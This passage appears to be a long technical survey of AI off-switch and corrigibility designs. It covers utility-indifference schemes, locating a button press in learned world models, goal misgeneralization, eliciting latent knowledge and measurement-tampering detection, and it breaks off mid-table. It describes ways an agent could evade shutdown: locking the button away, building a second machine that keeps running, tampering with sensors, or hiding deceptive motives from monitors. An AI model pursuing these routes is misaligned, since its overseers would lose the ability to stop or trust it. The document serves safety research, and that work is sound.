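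A drawback of this design is that both subagents plan with false beliefs. The combined agent would bet that the button has nothing to do with the people standing next to it, and an outsider who knew better could win money from it. One commenter pointed out that such an agent has no reason to give people access to the button. It might prefer to put the button in a vault full of sensors with nobody near it, since in its plans people can't affect the button but could cut a wire or block a camera. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent would not particularly care if its work killed the operators as a side effect. Their design also needs a safe default action that isn't the shutdown subagent's favorite, or that subagent will veto everything else.

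In this design, a rock falling on the button counts as a press if "button = pressed" means the button is down. The rock pushes the button down, the shutdown subagent wins the bet, and the agent stops. *stop buttons and causal graphs*, a short online post, describes a related design with the same property. The agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off once it sees the button go down. It makes no serious effort to press the button, but it won't avoid standing on the button if someone leaves it on the floor.

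### Making the term depend on what people want

*Stop button*, a 2021 post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, moves the intervention from the button to people. The agent compares two imagined versions of the world. In version s, a person tries to press the button, and in version f, nobody does. The agent then chooses the policy that maximises

U = B_s + V_f

B is 1 if the button gets pressed and the agent shuts down, and 0 otherwise. V is the utility function for the agent's ordinary work. B_s is the value of B in version s, and V_f is the value of V in version f.

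Suppose a full period of undisturbed work gives V = 1, and a stop gives V = 0. Rocks fall on the button in 10% of periods. Leaving aside the small cost of carrying out each policy, the agent's options are:

| Policy | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button as it is | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Lock the button away | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Press the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fit a guard that blocks rocks but not fingers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
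| Build a second machine that works on after a stop | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent also has no reason to persuade anyone, because both versions of the world fix in advance whether people try to press the button. Unlike Holtman's agent or the one in Soares and colleagues' model, it does have a reason to fit the guard, because a press without a human lowers V_f and a guard that lets fingers through leaves B_s at 1.

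The second machine scores as well as the guard. B covers only the agent's own shutdown, not that of anything it has built, so the agent can stop when a person presses the button and leave the other machine running. tailcalled recognises this problem and notes that the possibility of non-human presses makes it worse, because a falling rock can't shut down a machine that has no button.

The post mentions other side effects. A person might trip on the way to the button, so the agent has a reason to watch people closely and to press the button for them once it is sure they want it pressed. The designers also have to decide whose wishes count. If any human counts, the agent must be ready to stop for a single objector anywhere. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, aliens alter people's minds to make them want to press the button, and the agent presses it for them.

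Nate Soares, lead author of *Corrigibility*, objected that in reality nobody sets people's wishes from outside. In his example, people see what an agent is doing and want to stop it, but the agent locks the door to its button and explains that only wishes with no ordinary cause count. tailcalled answered that the training would rule this out. In version s, a policy of locking the door fails regardless of why people want to stop the agent, and if they already want to press the button, setting the variable for that wish changes nothing.

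Soares objected that an agent trained only in worlds where something holds people's wishes fixed might notice, once in use, that nothing is holding them fixed any more, and its training would then guarantee little. He also thought it might behave frighteningly during training to see whether people reacted, and so find out which kind of world it was in. tailcalled later accepted that a purely counterfactual design takes the agent far from the situations it will actually meet, and suggested combining counterfactuals with ordinary conditional probabilities.

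### The variable that both proposals need

Setting a variable with "do" disconnects it from its causes in the model. An agent that plans this way wants everything between that variable and its own computer to work, but has no similar reason to maintain the parts that come before it. The choice of variable therefore determines how much of the off switch the agent will maintain.

If Wentworth and Lorell's "button" refers to the button's position, the subagents want the wire to carry the signal. If it refers by mistake to the bit in the computer, each subagent plans as though the bit will have the right value whatever happens to the wire, so neither objects to a successor with no wire. If it refers to the operator's decision, both want every step from her hand to the computer to work, and want to know whether a 1 came from her or from a rock.

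Wentworth and Lorell list this among the problems they don't try to solve. The subagents have to agree on what counts as a press to settle their bet, and their idea of a press has to keep matching the operator's as they learn more.

tailcalled requires a world model with separate parts, one of which corresponds to a human wanting to press the button. The post suggests building two models, one of physics and one of people, that interact only through people's bodies. A designer could then swap in a different model of people without changing the physics. The people in the new model would have to press the button in ways that real people do, or the agent might learn to allow only some strange kind of press that nobody would ever attempt. If the agent instead learns one large model from its data, someone has to find the wish to press among thousands of unlabelled quantities before either B_s or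 V_f means anything.

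## Finding the press in a learned world model

The quantities in a learned world model are unlabelled, so the designers need a rule that takes the model's internal state and returns e = 1 for a press event and e = 0 otherwise. They can write the rule by hand, train it on labelled cases, or use extra sensors and experiments to find out what each internal quantity responds to.

### Why unlabelled data don't isolate the press

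A model can predict its data perfectly with variables that each mix together several things in the workshop. The designers therefore can't count on finding a separate variable for the press by looking through the model's variables.

Take two quantities that vary independently, the force on the button, f, and the brightness of the room, b. Suppose each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A second model could use these variables instead:

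u = (f + b)/√2
v = (f − b)/√2

These also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and they carry the same information as f and b, since f = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. The second model therefore generates the same camera images and readings as the first. A designer who mistook u for the force on the button could build an agent that stops when someone turns on the lights.

Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves. Two or more independent latent variables with continuous distributions can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one and leave the data unchanged. The team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and the settings often mattered more than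 the choice of method, and without labels the team had no reliable way to pick out the good runs.

The theorem assumes no restrictions on how the latent variables produce the data, so designers can avoid its conclusion by adding some. It also doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no variable like e. But it removes any general reason to expect that more footage of the workshop will give the press its own variable.

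### Writing the rule by hand

A handwritten rule needs a model that people can read. Holtman gives an example in his 2021 paper, where the model's state is a long list of physical objects, each with an estimated position, motion and orientation. The list might include apples, paperclips and even single electrons. He detects intruders near the agent's computer with a function that searches the list for anything that shouldn't be there. A similar function could detect presses by returning 1 whenever the list has a hand touching the button and the button is down.

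This rule needs no training data of its own. The designers pick the variable themselves and can inspect their choice. They can also edit the list to put an imaginary rock on the button and check that the rule returns 0. Holtman proposes such edits for other purposes, such as adding an imaginary barrier around the computer so that nobody has to build a real one.

The rule fails if the list is wrong. Holtman warns that some sensor inputs may fool the system that builds the list into misplacing many objects, and a glove on the button could be listed as a hand. The rule also accepts a child's hand, and the designers can't easily exclude it, because the list contains physical objects with positions and motions, and a decision to stop the agent isn't one.

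If the model is what Holtman calls almost a black box, designers may be able to extract only predicted sensor readings from it. A handwritten rule could then refer only to those readings, which would give the agent the same reason to tamper with its inputs that the reading agent had to cut its wire.

*Half-baked idea*, an online forum post, suggests specifying only a few properties of the thing the agent should care about and letting the agent search for it. In the post's example, a camera watches a room full of animals, and the designers want the agent to care about the animals, not their images. They specify the animals' size, speed and way of moving. The agent then looks for a world model containing objects with those properties. But the shapes on the camera's screen move in the same way, so the agent might settle on those instead.

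As a remedy, the post proposes choosing the model with the most objects of the specified kind. The world contains many animals that no camera is watching, so a model of real animals should contain more of them than a model of a screen. The method needs a limit on model complexity, since the agent could otherwise add as many animals as it liked. One commenter objected that the agent might match the properties to atoms or cells, and that the method relies too heavily on whoever writes the properties.

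The remedy has a further weakness for an off switch, because there may be only one button, with a camera pointed at it. Few presses would then happen out of view, so real presses wouldn't outnumber their images. A falling rock also shares many properties with a pressing finger, since both move towards the button, push it down and stop.

### Training on labelled cases

The designers can collect examples of a press instead of describing one. Suppose they record 200 moments in a workshop. In 100 of them, an operator decides to stop the agent and pushes the button. In the other 100, nobody pushes it, although operators sometimes walk past or reach over it. A supervisor watches each recording, talks to the operator and labels the case 1 if it was a press and 0 if it wasn't. The recordings include no cases where a rock falls on the button or a child touches it.

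A training program then adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels. At least eight concepts fit all 200 cases. The designers next add cases in which rocks fall on the button, and then cases in which children press it. The supervisor labels all these new cases 0. The table shows which concepts still fit after each addition.

| Concept | Original 200 cases | With rocks added | With rocks and children added |
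|---|---|---|---|
| The bit in the computer is 1 | fits | fails | fails |
| There is a voltage on the wire | fits | fails | fails |
| The button is down | fits | fails | fails |
| A hand is pushing the button down | fits | fits | fails |
| The image looks like a hand pushing the button | fits | fits | fails |
| The image looks like an adult pushing the button | fits | fits | fits |
| An operator decided to stop the agent and pushed the button | fits | fits | fits |
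| The supervisor believes that an operator decided to stop the agent and pushed the button | fits | fits | fits |

More cases of the original kind would not help. If a classifier made no errors on another 200 ordinary cases, the designers could be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases was below about 1.5%, but it might still misclassify every case in which a rock falls on the button.

The labels rule out some concepts, and the training program's tendencies determine which of the rest is learned. Like AIXI, such programs often favour simple concepts, such as "the button is down".

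The supervisor's belief is a special case because it matches the supervisor's labels by definition. If an operator's hand slips and the supervisor mistakes the slip for a decision, the label is 1. That label counts against the concept the designers wanted and in favour of the supervisor's belief. The designers would need some check on the supervisor, such as a private note written by each operator at the time of the press.

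### The coin at the end of the level

In experiments with the video game CoinRun, agents learned the wrong one of two concepts that fit their training. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on varied levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

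The reward had been correct throughout training, but it never distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", just as the 200 labels never distinguish an operator's press from a rock's.

An agent that runs to the end of a level sometimes touches the coin on the way, which can make its results look better than they are. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often this happens by accident, got it in 55.50%, so nearly all of the apparent success had little to do with pursuing the coin.

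The agents might have learned to go right, or they might have learned to head for the wall where the coin usually stood. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent passed through in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. So two parts of one trained system had learned different wrong concepts. Designers who found a good press variable in an agent's world model would still have to check that the agent's actions depended on that variable.

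In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent's learning process happened to favour colour. A similar ambiguity arises for a press classifier trained on the 200 cases the first time the button goes down without a hand on it.

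### How many deciding cases it takes

A few informative cases can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if its position was random in 2% of their training levels, and more randomisation helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Those agents learned to collect coins anywhere, though they had never trained with one in the left or middle of a level.

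The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, then let its position vary within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. We therefore can't infer from these results a fixed number of rock cases that would be enough for a press classifier. Even 2% may be a lot of cases, since it would be 2,000 levels in a training run of 100,000.

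Rare cases also have little effect on an average score. If rocks make up one case in 1,000, a classifier that learned "the button is down" would be right 99.9% of the time and wrong about every rock. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains agents to minimize their largest shortfall in any level. By that standard, the classifier's failure on rocks would count in full however rare they are, provided the designers include rocks among the possible cases.

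An agent that does poorly on new cases may have learned the wrong concept, or it may be incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* checks which by also measuring how well agents pursue a likely wrong goal. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests, and only the chests bring reward. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake. Designers of an off switch could similarly count how often the agent stops when the button is down but nobody has pressed it.

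Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal check. They compare how well an agent's path fits the assumption that it is pursuing some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, an agent that went to the goal's old position was classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and acted randomly when off it. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

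### Keeping several concepts and asking for a label

The training program can learn several candidate concepts before choosing one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train several classifiers that agree on the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on new, unlabelled data. They then ask for labels on a few cases where the classifiers disagree and keep the classifier that does best.

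In the workshop, suppose each of the eight concepts in the table has its own classifier. A label for one rock case rules out three concepts, and a label for a child's press rules out two more. The designers could then hold a photograph of an adult pressing the button in front of the camera while a rock lies on the real button. If the supervisor labels this 0, that label rules out the concept about an image of an adult. The two remaining concepts are the operator's decision and the supervisor's belief about it. No further label from the same supervisor can favour the decision over the belief.

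This count is idealised, since a real program wouldn't produce one neat classifier for each line of the table. The method also needs unlabelled footage that includes unusual events. If the footage doesn't show a rock falling on the button, the classifiers may disagree about harmless things like the lighting, and the designers will use their labels on those.

*CoinRun* tests an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) that keeps learning in the levels where the coin has moved, but receives no reward information there. The paper reports that ACE learned to go for the coin. This result is useful, but Langosco and colleagues' main test was harder because their agents had no experience of the changed levels. An off switch may also have to work in a kind of emergency that the agent has never experienced.

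### Success signals in generated worlds

Designers may also want to train an agent inside its learned world model, where imagined presses are easy to generate and harmless. They then need to tell whether an imagined press has happened. In an ordinary simulator, they can check directly whether a finger has pushed a button because the simulator stores the exact position of every object, but a learned model that generates video doesn't store these positions.

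*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three substitutes on two robot tasks, pressing a bell and repositioning a bottle. The first was an image classifier trained on 3,000 recorded attempts from a simulator. The second was a general vision-language model that judged a sequence of images without extra training. The third compared each generated image with a picture of the finished task. Jin and colleagues used each signal to train a robot's control policy in seven video-generating world models, then tested every policy in the original simulator, which has an exact success test.

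| Training signal | Bell | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Image classifier, mean of seven models | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Vision-language model, mean of seven models | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Similarity to a goal image, mean of seven models | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Simulator's own success test, training in the simulator | 87.3% | 78.9% |

All 42 combinations of task, signal and world model beat the starting policy, so even a rough success signal was useful for training, but they all fell well short of training in the simulator. Some of that gap may come from errors in the generated video, which the comparison doesn't separate from errors in the signals. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because each comes from a single training run and Jin and colleagues selected the best version of each policy on the same test episodes.

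One world model was best for the bell and another for the bottle, whichever of the three signals Jin and colleagues used. They point out that this agreement doesn't rule out a bias that the signals share. All three signals are judgments of images, and the experiment included no stray object landing on the bell, so it doesn't show whether any of the signals would distinguish a robot's press from a rock's.

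Good image predictions don't guarantee that a world model tracks contact well, either. In a separate test, robots had to insert a plug using models that predicted both video and touch. Genie Envisioner predicted the touch sensor's images better than Vidar did, by one standard measure of image similarity (0.456 to 0.278). But Genie Envisioner succeeded in none of its ten attempts, while Vidar succeeded in seven. Vidar did better on a measure of contact timing, which may matter more for a press variable than a sharp picture of the button.

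### Adding sensors and running experiments

The concepts in the table are hard to separate partly because the agent has so little evidence. A button that senses skin would respond to a finger but not a rock. Jin and colleagues' tests on a physical robot suggest that touch can supply information a camera misses. The robot picked up a fragile chip in 9 of 20 attempts with a touch sensor and 3 of 20 without one. On a table-wiping task, it succeeded 6 times with the sensor and 4 times without. The samples are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

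A new sensor changes the probability of a human press, as the camera did in the earlier calculation, but the designers still have to choose which variable the utility term uses. A skin sensor also reacts to a child. To find out what an internal variable tracks, designers can change one thing in the workshop at a time and watch which internal quantities respond. Suppose four quantities in the model perfectly track the camera image of a hand on the button, the real hand, the button's position and the voltage at the computer. They would respond as follows:

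| Experiment | Image of a hand | Real hand | Button's position | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a rock on the button | no | no | yes | yes |
| Push the button by hand with the wire disconnected | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Apply a voltage to the wire | no | no | no | yes |
| Show the camera a recording of a hand pressing the button | yes | no | no | no |

Each column has a different pattern, so the four experiments would identify all four quantities without any labelled examples. A real model's variables won't respond this neatly. The model learns about the hand only through its sensors, so a good enough recording may make its hand variable wrong too. If the model has a skin sensor, the recording won't match the rest of the evidence, and the two variables are more likely to respond differently.

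Experiments also solve the problem of the mixed variables u and v. Suppose the designers leave the lights alone and add weights to the button until the average of f has risen by 2. Then b doesn't change, but u and v both rise by about 1.41. A learner that knows the experiment affected only one underlying quantity can therefore reject the model with u and v.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) shows that when all the relationships in a model are linear, one intervention on each latent variable is enough to recover the variables. If even one variable never has its own intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of linearity. It shows that, under certain technical conditions,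 two different interventions on each variable are enough if each one completely overrides the variable's usual causes.

These results recover the variables but not their names, so a person still has to identify which one represents the press. For agents that can act, the algorithm from Murjani and Patel's 2026 paper can find an action that would distinguish between two fully specified models, which helps designers choose an experiment.

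The operator's decision is the hardest variable to set in an experiment. An engineer can drop a rock or cut a wire, but can't make an operator sincerely decide to stop the agent. If the engineer tells her to press the button, she presses it because of the instruction. A model trained on such tests might learn to recognise an operator following instructions. The designers could instead make the agent do something that looks dangerous and let the operators respond as they see fit. That changes the operators' reasons for stopping the agent, but it also changes what the agent is doing, so it isn't the clean intervention the theorems require.

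### A model that misplaces the agent's own actions

Holtman describes a learned model that predicts all its past data correctly but gets the agent's own actions wrong. The agent plans with a function L(s′, s, a), which gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. It chooses an action by comparing the predicted results for different values of a.

The model may also contain a picture of the agent's own computer, perhaps built from sensor data or from design documents that the agent read online. The real computer works out an action and sends it to the motors, so the model could predict the motors' movements from the pictured computer without using the action input *a*. These predictions have been right so far because the pictured computer and the real one chose the same actions in all the data.

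The fault matters when the agent plans. If the agent considers turning left instead of right, the computer pictured in its world model still turns right, so the model predicts the same outcome for every option. A table that only stored what had followed each past state would have the same fault.

Holtman's first remedy is a preference for simpler models, since a model that uses the action a directly may be shorter than one that simulates a whole computer. His second is random exploration, in which the agent occasionally ignores its plan and picks an action at random. If it has ten possible actions and explores on 10% of its steps, it will pick randomly about 100 times in 1,000 steps, and about 90 of those actions will differ from the planned one. A model that follows the simulated computer's plan will assume the wrong action in those 90 steps and mispredict the results wherever the action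 matters, while a model that uses a will avoid these errors. Holtman expects the two remedies together to usually produce a model with the actions in the right place, provided the agent has enough data.

Like the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, exploration works here because it separates two things that otherwise always occur together. It is less useful for separating presses from rocks, because an agent that moves at random might take years to knock a rock onto its button and might damage the off switch first. Holtman lists such damage among the possible failures of his designs, and he would turn off random exploration whenever something has entered the protected area around the agent's computer. People can usually get examples of rocks landing on the button more safely by running planned experiments.

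### When the model's ontology changes

Even a correct press variable may not last, because the agent continues to learn and may change its ontology, the set of things and properties its model uses to describe the world. If the agent replaces a model of hands and buttons with one of forces and surfaces, a rule written for the old model may no longer refer to anything.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one when both have a finite number of hidden states. The method matches old states with new ones so that matching states behave as similarly as possible when the agent acts. If a new state partly matches several old ones, its utility is a weighted average of theirs. De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped it would prompt others to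 find better ones.

Suppose the old model has two states, "up" and "pressed", and the agent's utility term refers to "pressed". The agent then learns a model with three states, in which the button is up, under a finger or under a rock. The finger and the rock both produce a reading of 1, so if the reading is most of what the models predict, both match "pressed" better than "up". The agent then gives the rock the same utility as a press. The old model contained no rocks, so it can't be used to determine which of the two new states the designers meant. They would have to supply a label or a definition when "pressed" splits into two states.

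The designers could instead keep the old model permanently and use it only to judge whether a press occurs. The agent would plan with its new model, predict the camera images and readings, and pass these to the old model. This preserves the old rule, including its mistakes, and any plan that produced the right images would count as producing a press.

Wentworth and Lorell, whose design with two subagents needs a stable idea of a press, studied which latent variables carry over between models in *Natural Latents* (2025). They assume that two models make the same predictions about everything observable but may explain it with different latent variables. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observations, such as the views from two cameras. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

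- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose the old model has a natural latent Λ and the new model has a latent variable M that meets the mediation condition. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must be constant given M. M therefore determines Λ, and the agent can compute the old variable from the new model. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions do, and that no weaker conditions guarantee a translation without further assumptions about the models.

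Whether a press is natural depends on which observations the designers choose. Suppose X₁ is the reading and X₂ is the camera image. The button's position is close to natural, because either observation usually reveals it. The operator's decision isn't, because a reading of 1 alone can't reveal whether she or a rock pushed the button. With two cameras, "a hand is pushing the button" could meet the redundancy condition. The decision might meet it too if the operator's face and voice each revealed her intention, but people don't always show what they intend.

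The assumption that both models make the same predictions is also strong. An agent often changes its ontology because the new one predicts better. If the old model didn't account for rocks and the new one does, their predictions differ in exactly the cases where the designers most need a translation.

Holtman advised Turner to avoid building agents that rebuild their own reasoning from the ground up. This would make ontology changes easier to manage. If the learning system always stores the state of the world in the same format, a handwritten rule can keep reading it. His 2021 designs also never use the agent's learned knowledge of its own computer to set up the world it plans in. But even in a fixed format, the meaning of the stored values can change as the agent learns, so a number that once tracked hands might later track gloves as well.

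An agent that can't modify itself could also build a second agent with a better reasoning system and its own ontology. Holtman suggests a safety device that stops the first agent if its predicted ability to achieve its goals, including through anything it builds, rises above a set limit. If the prediction passes the limit only after the second agent has started, the device stops only the first agent. Holtman regards the general problem of stopping such agents as unsolved.

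## Checking what caused the reading

A handwritten rule or a labelled classifier can recognise a button press only if it captures what a press is. Designers could instead collect ordinary presses that they trust, work out why the agent's world model predicts a reading of 1 in those cases, and check whether the same explanation holds for a new reading.

### A model that "knows" more than its sensors show

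*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the model to look for actions that lead to good-looking futures, and some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may represent this tampering because it needs that information to predict the images, even though the images don't reveal it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the model to report such facts. With an off switch, the model might represent a rock falling on the button while its only visible output is a predicted reading of 1.

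Designers could train a second program, a reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Did a person press the button?" They would train it on cases where people know the answer. A direct translator, which reports what the model represents, would do well on these cases, but so would a human simulator, which reports what a person looking at the sensors would believe. The two disagree only when the sensors fool people, and people can't label those cases correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that the training therefore gives an AI no reason to prefer telling the truth over telling people what they already think. Mistaken labels even favour the human simulator, just as they favoured the supervisor's belief in the labelled cases.

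*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center's contest for solutions, describes one strategy for detecting a human simulator. A program that imitates human reasoning needs a description of how people reason, so its internal activity should help another program predict human behaviour. Designers could penalise reporters that help in this way. But an honest reporter of button presses would also help, because people usually believe that someone pressed the button when someone did, so the penalty would apply to it too.

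### Finding a glider with two sensors

The Center later tried to avoid training a reporter on people's answers. It illustrated the new approach with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes in steps according to fixed rules. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

Imagine scientists who can't see the grid and don't know its rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They suspect that an object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider, but they don't know what it looks like.

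The scientists train a model to predict the readings. In the example, the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. They then search inside the model for an argument that explains why the pattern is so common. An argument that treats every cell as independent fails, because it gives A and B no connection. A better argument is that five cells sometimes form a glider and nothing then blocks it. A rough calculation from this argument predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is below the observed rate but far above the rate expected by coincidence.

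A program can also use this argument to test new cases by checking whether those five cells appeared in the model's grid and whether the path stayed clear. If both are true, a glider caused the pattern. Running the test doesn't require anyone to define a glider or understand the argument.

A more complete argument would include rarer causes. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation between A and B in the training data, and another pattern, the acorn, explains the remaining 0.01%. If the scientists used an argument that covers both, they would accept an acorn as normal. To avoid this, they could require an argument to explain only 99.9% of the correlation, and flag any new case that at least one such argument doesn't cover. An argument about gliders alone explains enough of the correlation but doesn't cover acorns, so they would flag an acorn.

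But this rule could flag almost everything, because nearly every case has some rare feature. Suppose a new case has a feature that only 1 in 10,000 training cases had. An argument that covers only cases without this feature still explains more than 99.9% of the correlation, and it fails to cover the new case. The Center hoped to define arguments so that no one could divide them up like this, but it had not shown that such a definition exists.

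The method can also reject real gliders. A glider gun is a larger pattern that produces a stream of gliders. If every glider in training formed by chance at the start, the explanation includes that origin, so the scientists would flag a glider from a gun. The Center suggested looking for the latest common cause of the two signals. For each new case, the scientists would search for an argument that explains the usual correlation, why A fired this time and why B fired this time. If some such argument explains the two signals separately, the case is suspect. If a glider from a gun passes A and then B, any explanation of B's signal should have to mention the glider that passed A, so the scientists should accept the case. The Center was unsure whether this would work, partly because it isn't clear what a correlation means in a single case.

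### The normal reason for a reading

The general method is mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains with the example of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted recordings, the diamond looks the same from one video frame to the next because its atoms stay in place. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the images still match, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation no longer applies, even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy.

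Let f(x) be some property of the model's output for input x, such as its probability that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the method is to estimate how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that usually make f vary. The aim is to find inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. For example, an operator in a strange hat is an unusual input, but the hat may not change how the model predicts the reading.

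One of the Center's proposed test problems resembles the case of a rock falling on the button. In a small grid world, a diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras that report only colour. A robot and a robber can push the diamond and rocks of various weights and colours. A model predicts the weight on the plate and the colours in front of the cameras. The task is to tell whether the diamond stayed in place or other objects produced the same colours and weight. The Center expects that simply training a classifier would work in such a small world, but considers it harder to solve the problem by comparing explanations.

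The method depends on a definition of "explanation", and in 2022 the Center didn't have an adequate one. It wanted something weaker than a proof, since nobody expects to prove that a large model will treat a diamond as a stable object. It was also unsure whether anyone could find the explanations even with a definition, and thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible. In an interview with Filan (2023) the next year, Mark Xu, who worked on the method at the Center, was still discussing how to define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically and how such anomalies relate to bad behaviour.

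A reader called Vaniver had already criticized that second problem in a comment on the forum version of the post by paulfchristiano (2022), arguing that the typical important case is an AI "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". A related worry is that a deceptive AI might behave well in training and badly later for the same reason, such as a wish to make paperclips, so its motives would show no anomaly. This is a more serious problem for monitoring an agent's motives than for checking a reading, because a rock and a hand push a button down in different ways.

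### Two sensors on the button

The Center's method applies fairly directly to off switches, though the Center doesn't discuss them. Suppose that in the trusted recordings the reading is 1 in 0.1% of seconds, and a camera reports a hand on the button in 0.1% of seconds. If the two were independent, they would happen together in 0.0001% of seconds, but they do so in 0.095%. In the world model, this is because a hand pushes the button down in front of the camera.

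Suppose that f is the model's probability that both sensors will respond at a given moment. It averages about 0.001, but in a new case it rises to 0.981, an increase of 0.98. If the hand accounts for 0.95 of that 0.98, the reading has its normal cause. If the hand accounts for only 0.03, something else produced most of the increase, and the agent flags the reading.

| Case | Reading | Camera reports a hand | Does a hand on the button explain both? |
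|---|---|---|---|
| Operator presses the button | 1 | yes | yes |
| Child presses the button | 1 | yes | yes |
| Operator's hand slips | 1 | yes | yes |
| Rock falls on the button | 1 | no | no |
| Rock falls beside a glove that looks like a hand | 1 | yes | no |
| Power surge sets the bit and replays an old camera frame | 1 | yes | no |
| Operator presses the button with a broom handle | 1 | no | no |

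Comparing the two sensors would be enough to detect the rock. The method improves on this in the glove and power surge cases, where both sensors respond and a person checking them would be fooled, but only if the world model represents the glove or the surge. If the agent has no evidence of a surge beyond the two false signals, its model may attribute them to a hand, leaving no latent knowledge to elicit.

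The broom handle case parallels the glider gun case. The operator wants to stop the agent, but does so in a way that the trusted recordings didn't include. This is more likely in an emergency, because people may be running, improvising or working in smoke. A flag therefore means that the reading had an unusual cause, and an agent that treated every flag as a spurious press could miss the stops that matter most.

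The child and the slip both pass because, in each case, the latest common cause of the two signals is a hand. To exclude the slip, designers could choose sensors with an earlier common cause. For example, they could require the operator to press the button and also say "stop" into a microphone. Her hand causes the first signal and her voice causes the second, so their latest common cause is her decision. However, the agent would miss a stop whenever she pressed the button without speaking, and a child who wanted to stop the agent could still pass by doing both.

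### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests simpler methods on language models. Each of its four datasets has a trusted part, where several yes-or-no measurements always match the truth, and a harder, untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. When all the measurements are positive, the case is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't. The model learns to predict the measurements, and a detector then has to separate real positives from fake ones without any true labels from the untrusted part. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

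In the first dataset, short Python programs manipulate a simulated vault that starts with a diamond inside. The three measurements are the highest shine of any object in the vault, the highest hardness of any object, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three checks, for instance by leaving a hard rock behind and overwriting the functions that report shine and contents.

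The two baselines were a model trained only on the trusted cases and a model trained to predict measurements on all the data, whose confidence served as the score. The most promising alternative was to probe for evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues took the untrusted cases where the measurements disagreed and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish them from trusted cases. They hoped that the model's internal activity would be similar whether tampering fooled every measurement or only some. The dirtiness probe was trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives would look the least like trusted cases. Exclusion fine-tuning left untrusted cases with all-positive measurements out of one part of the training.

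| Dataset | What the detector must judge | Measurements | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
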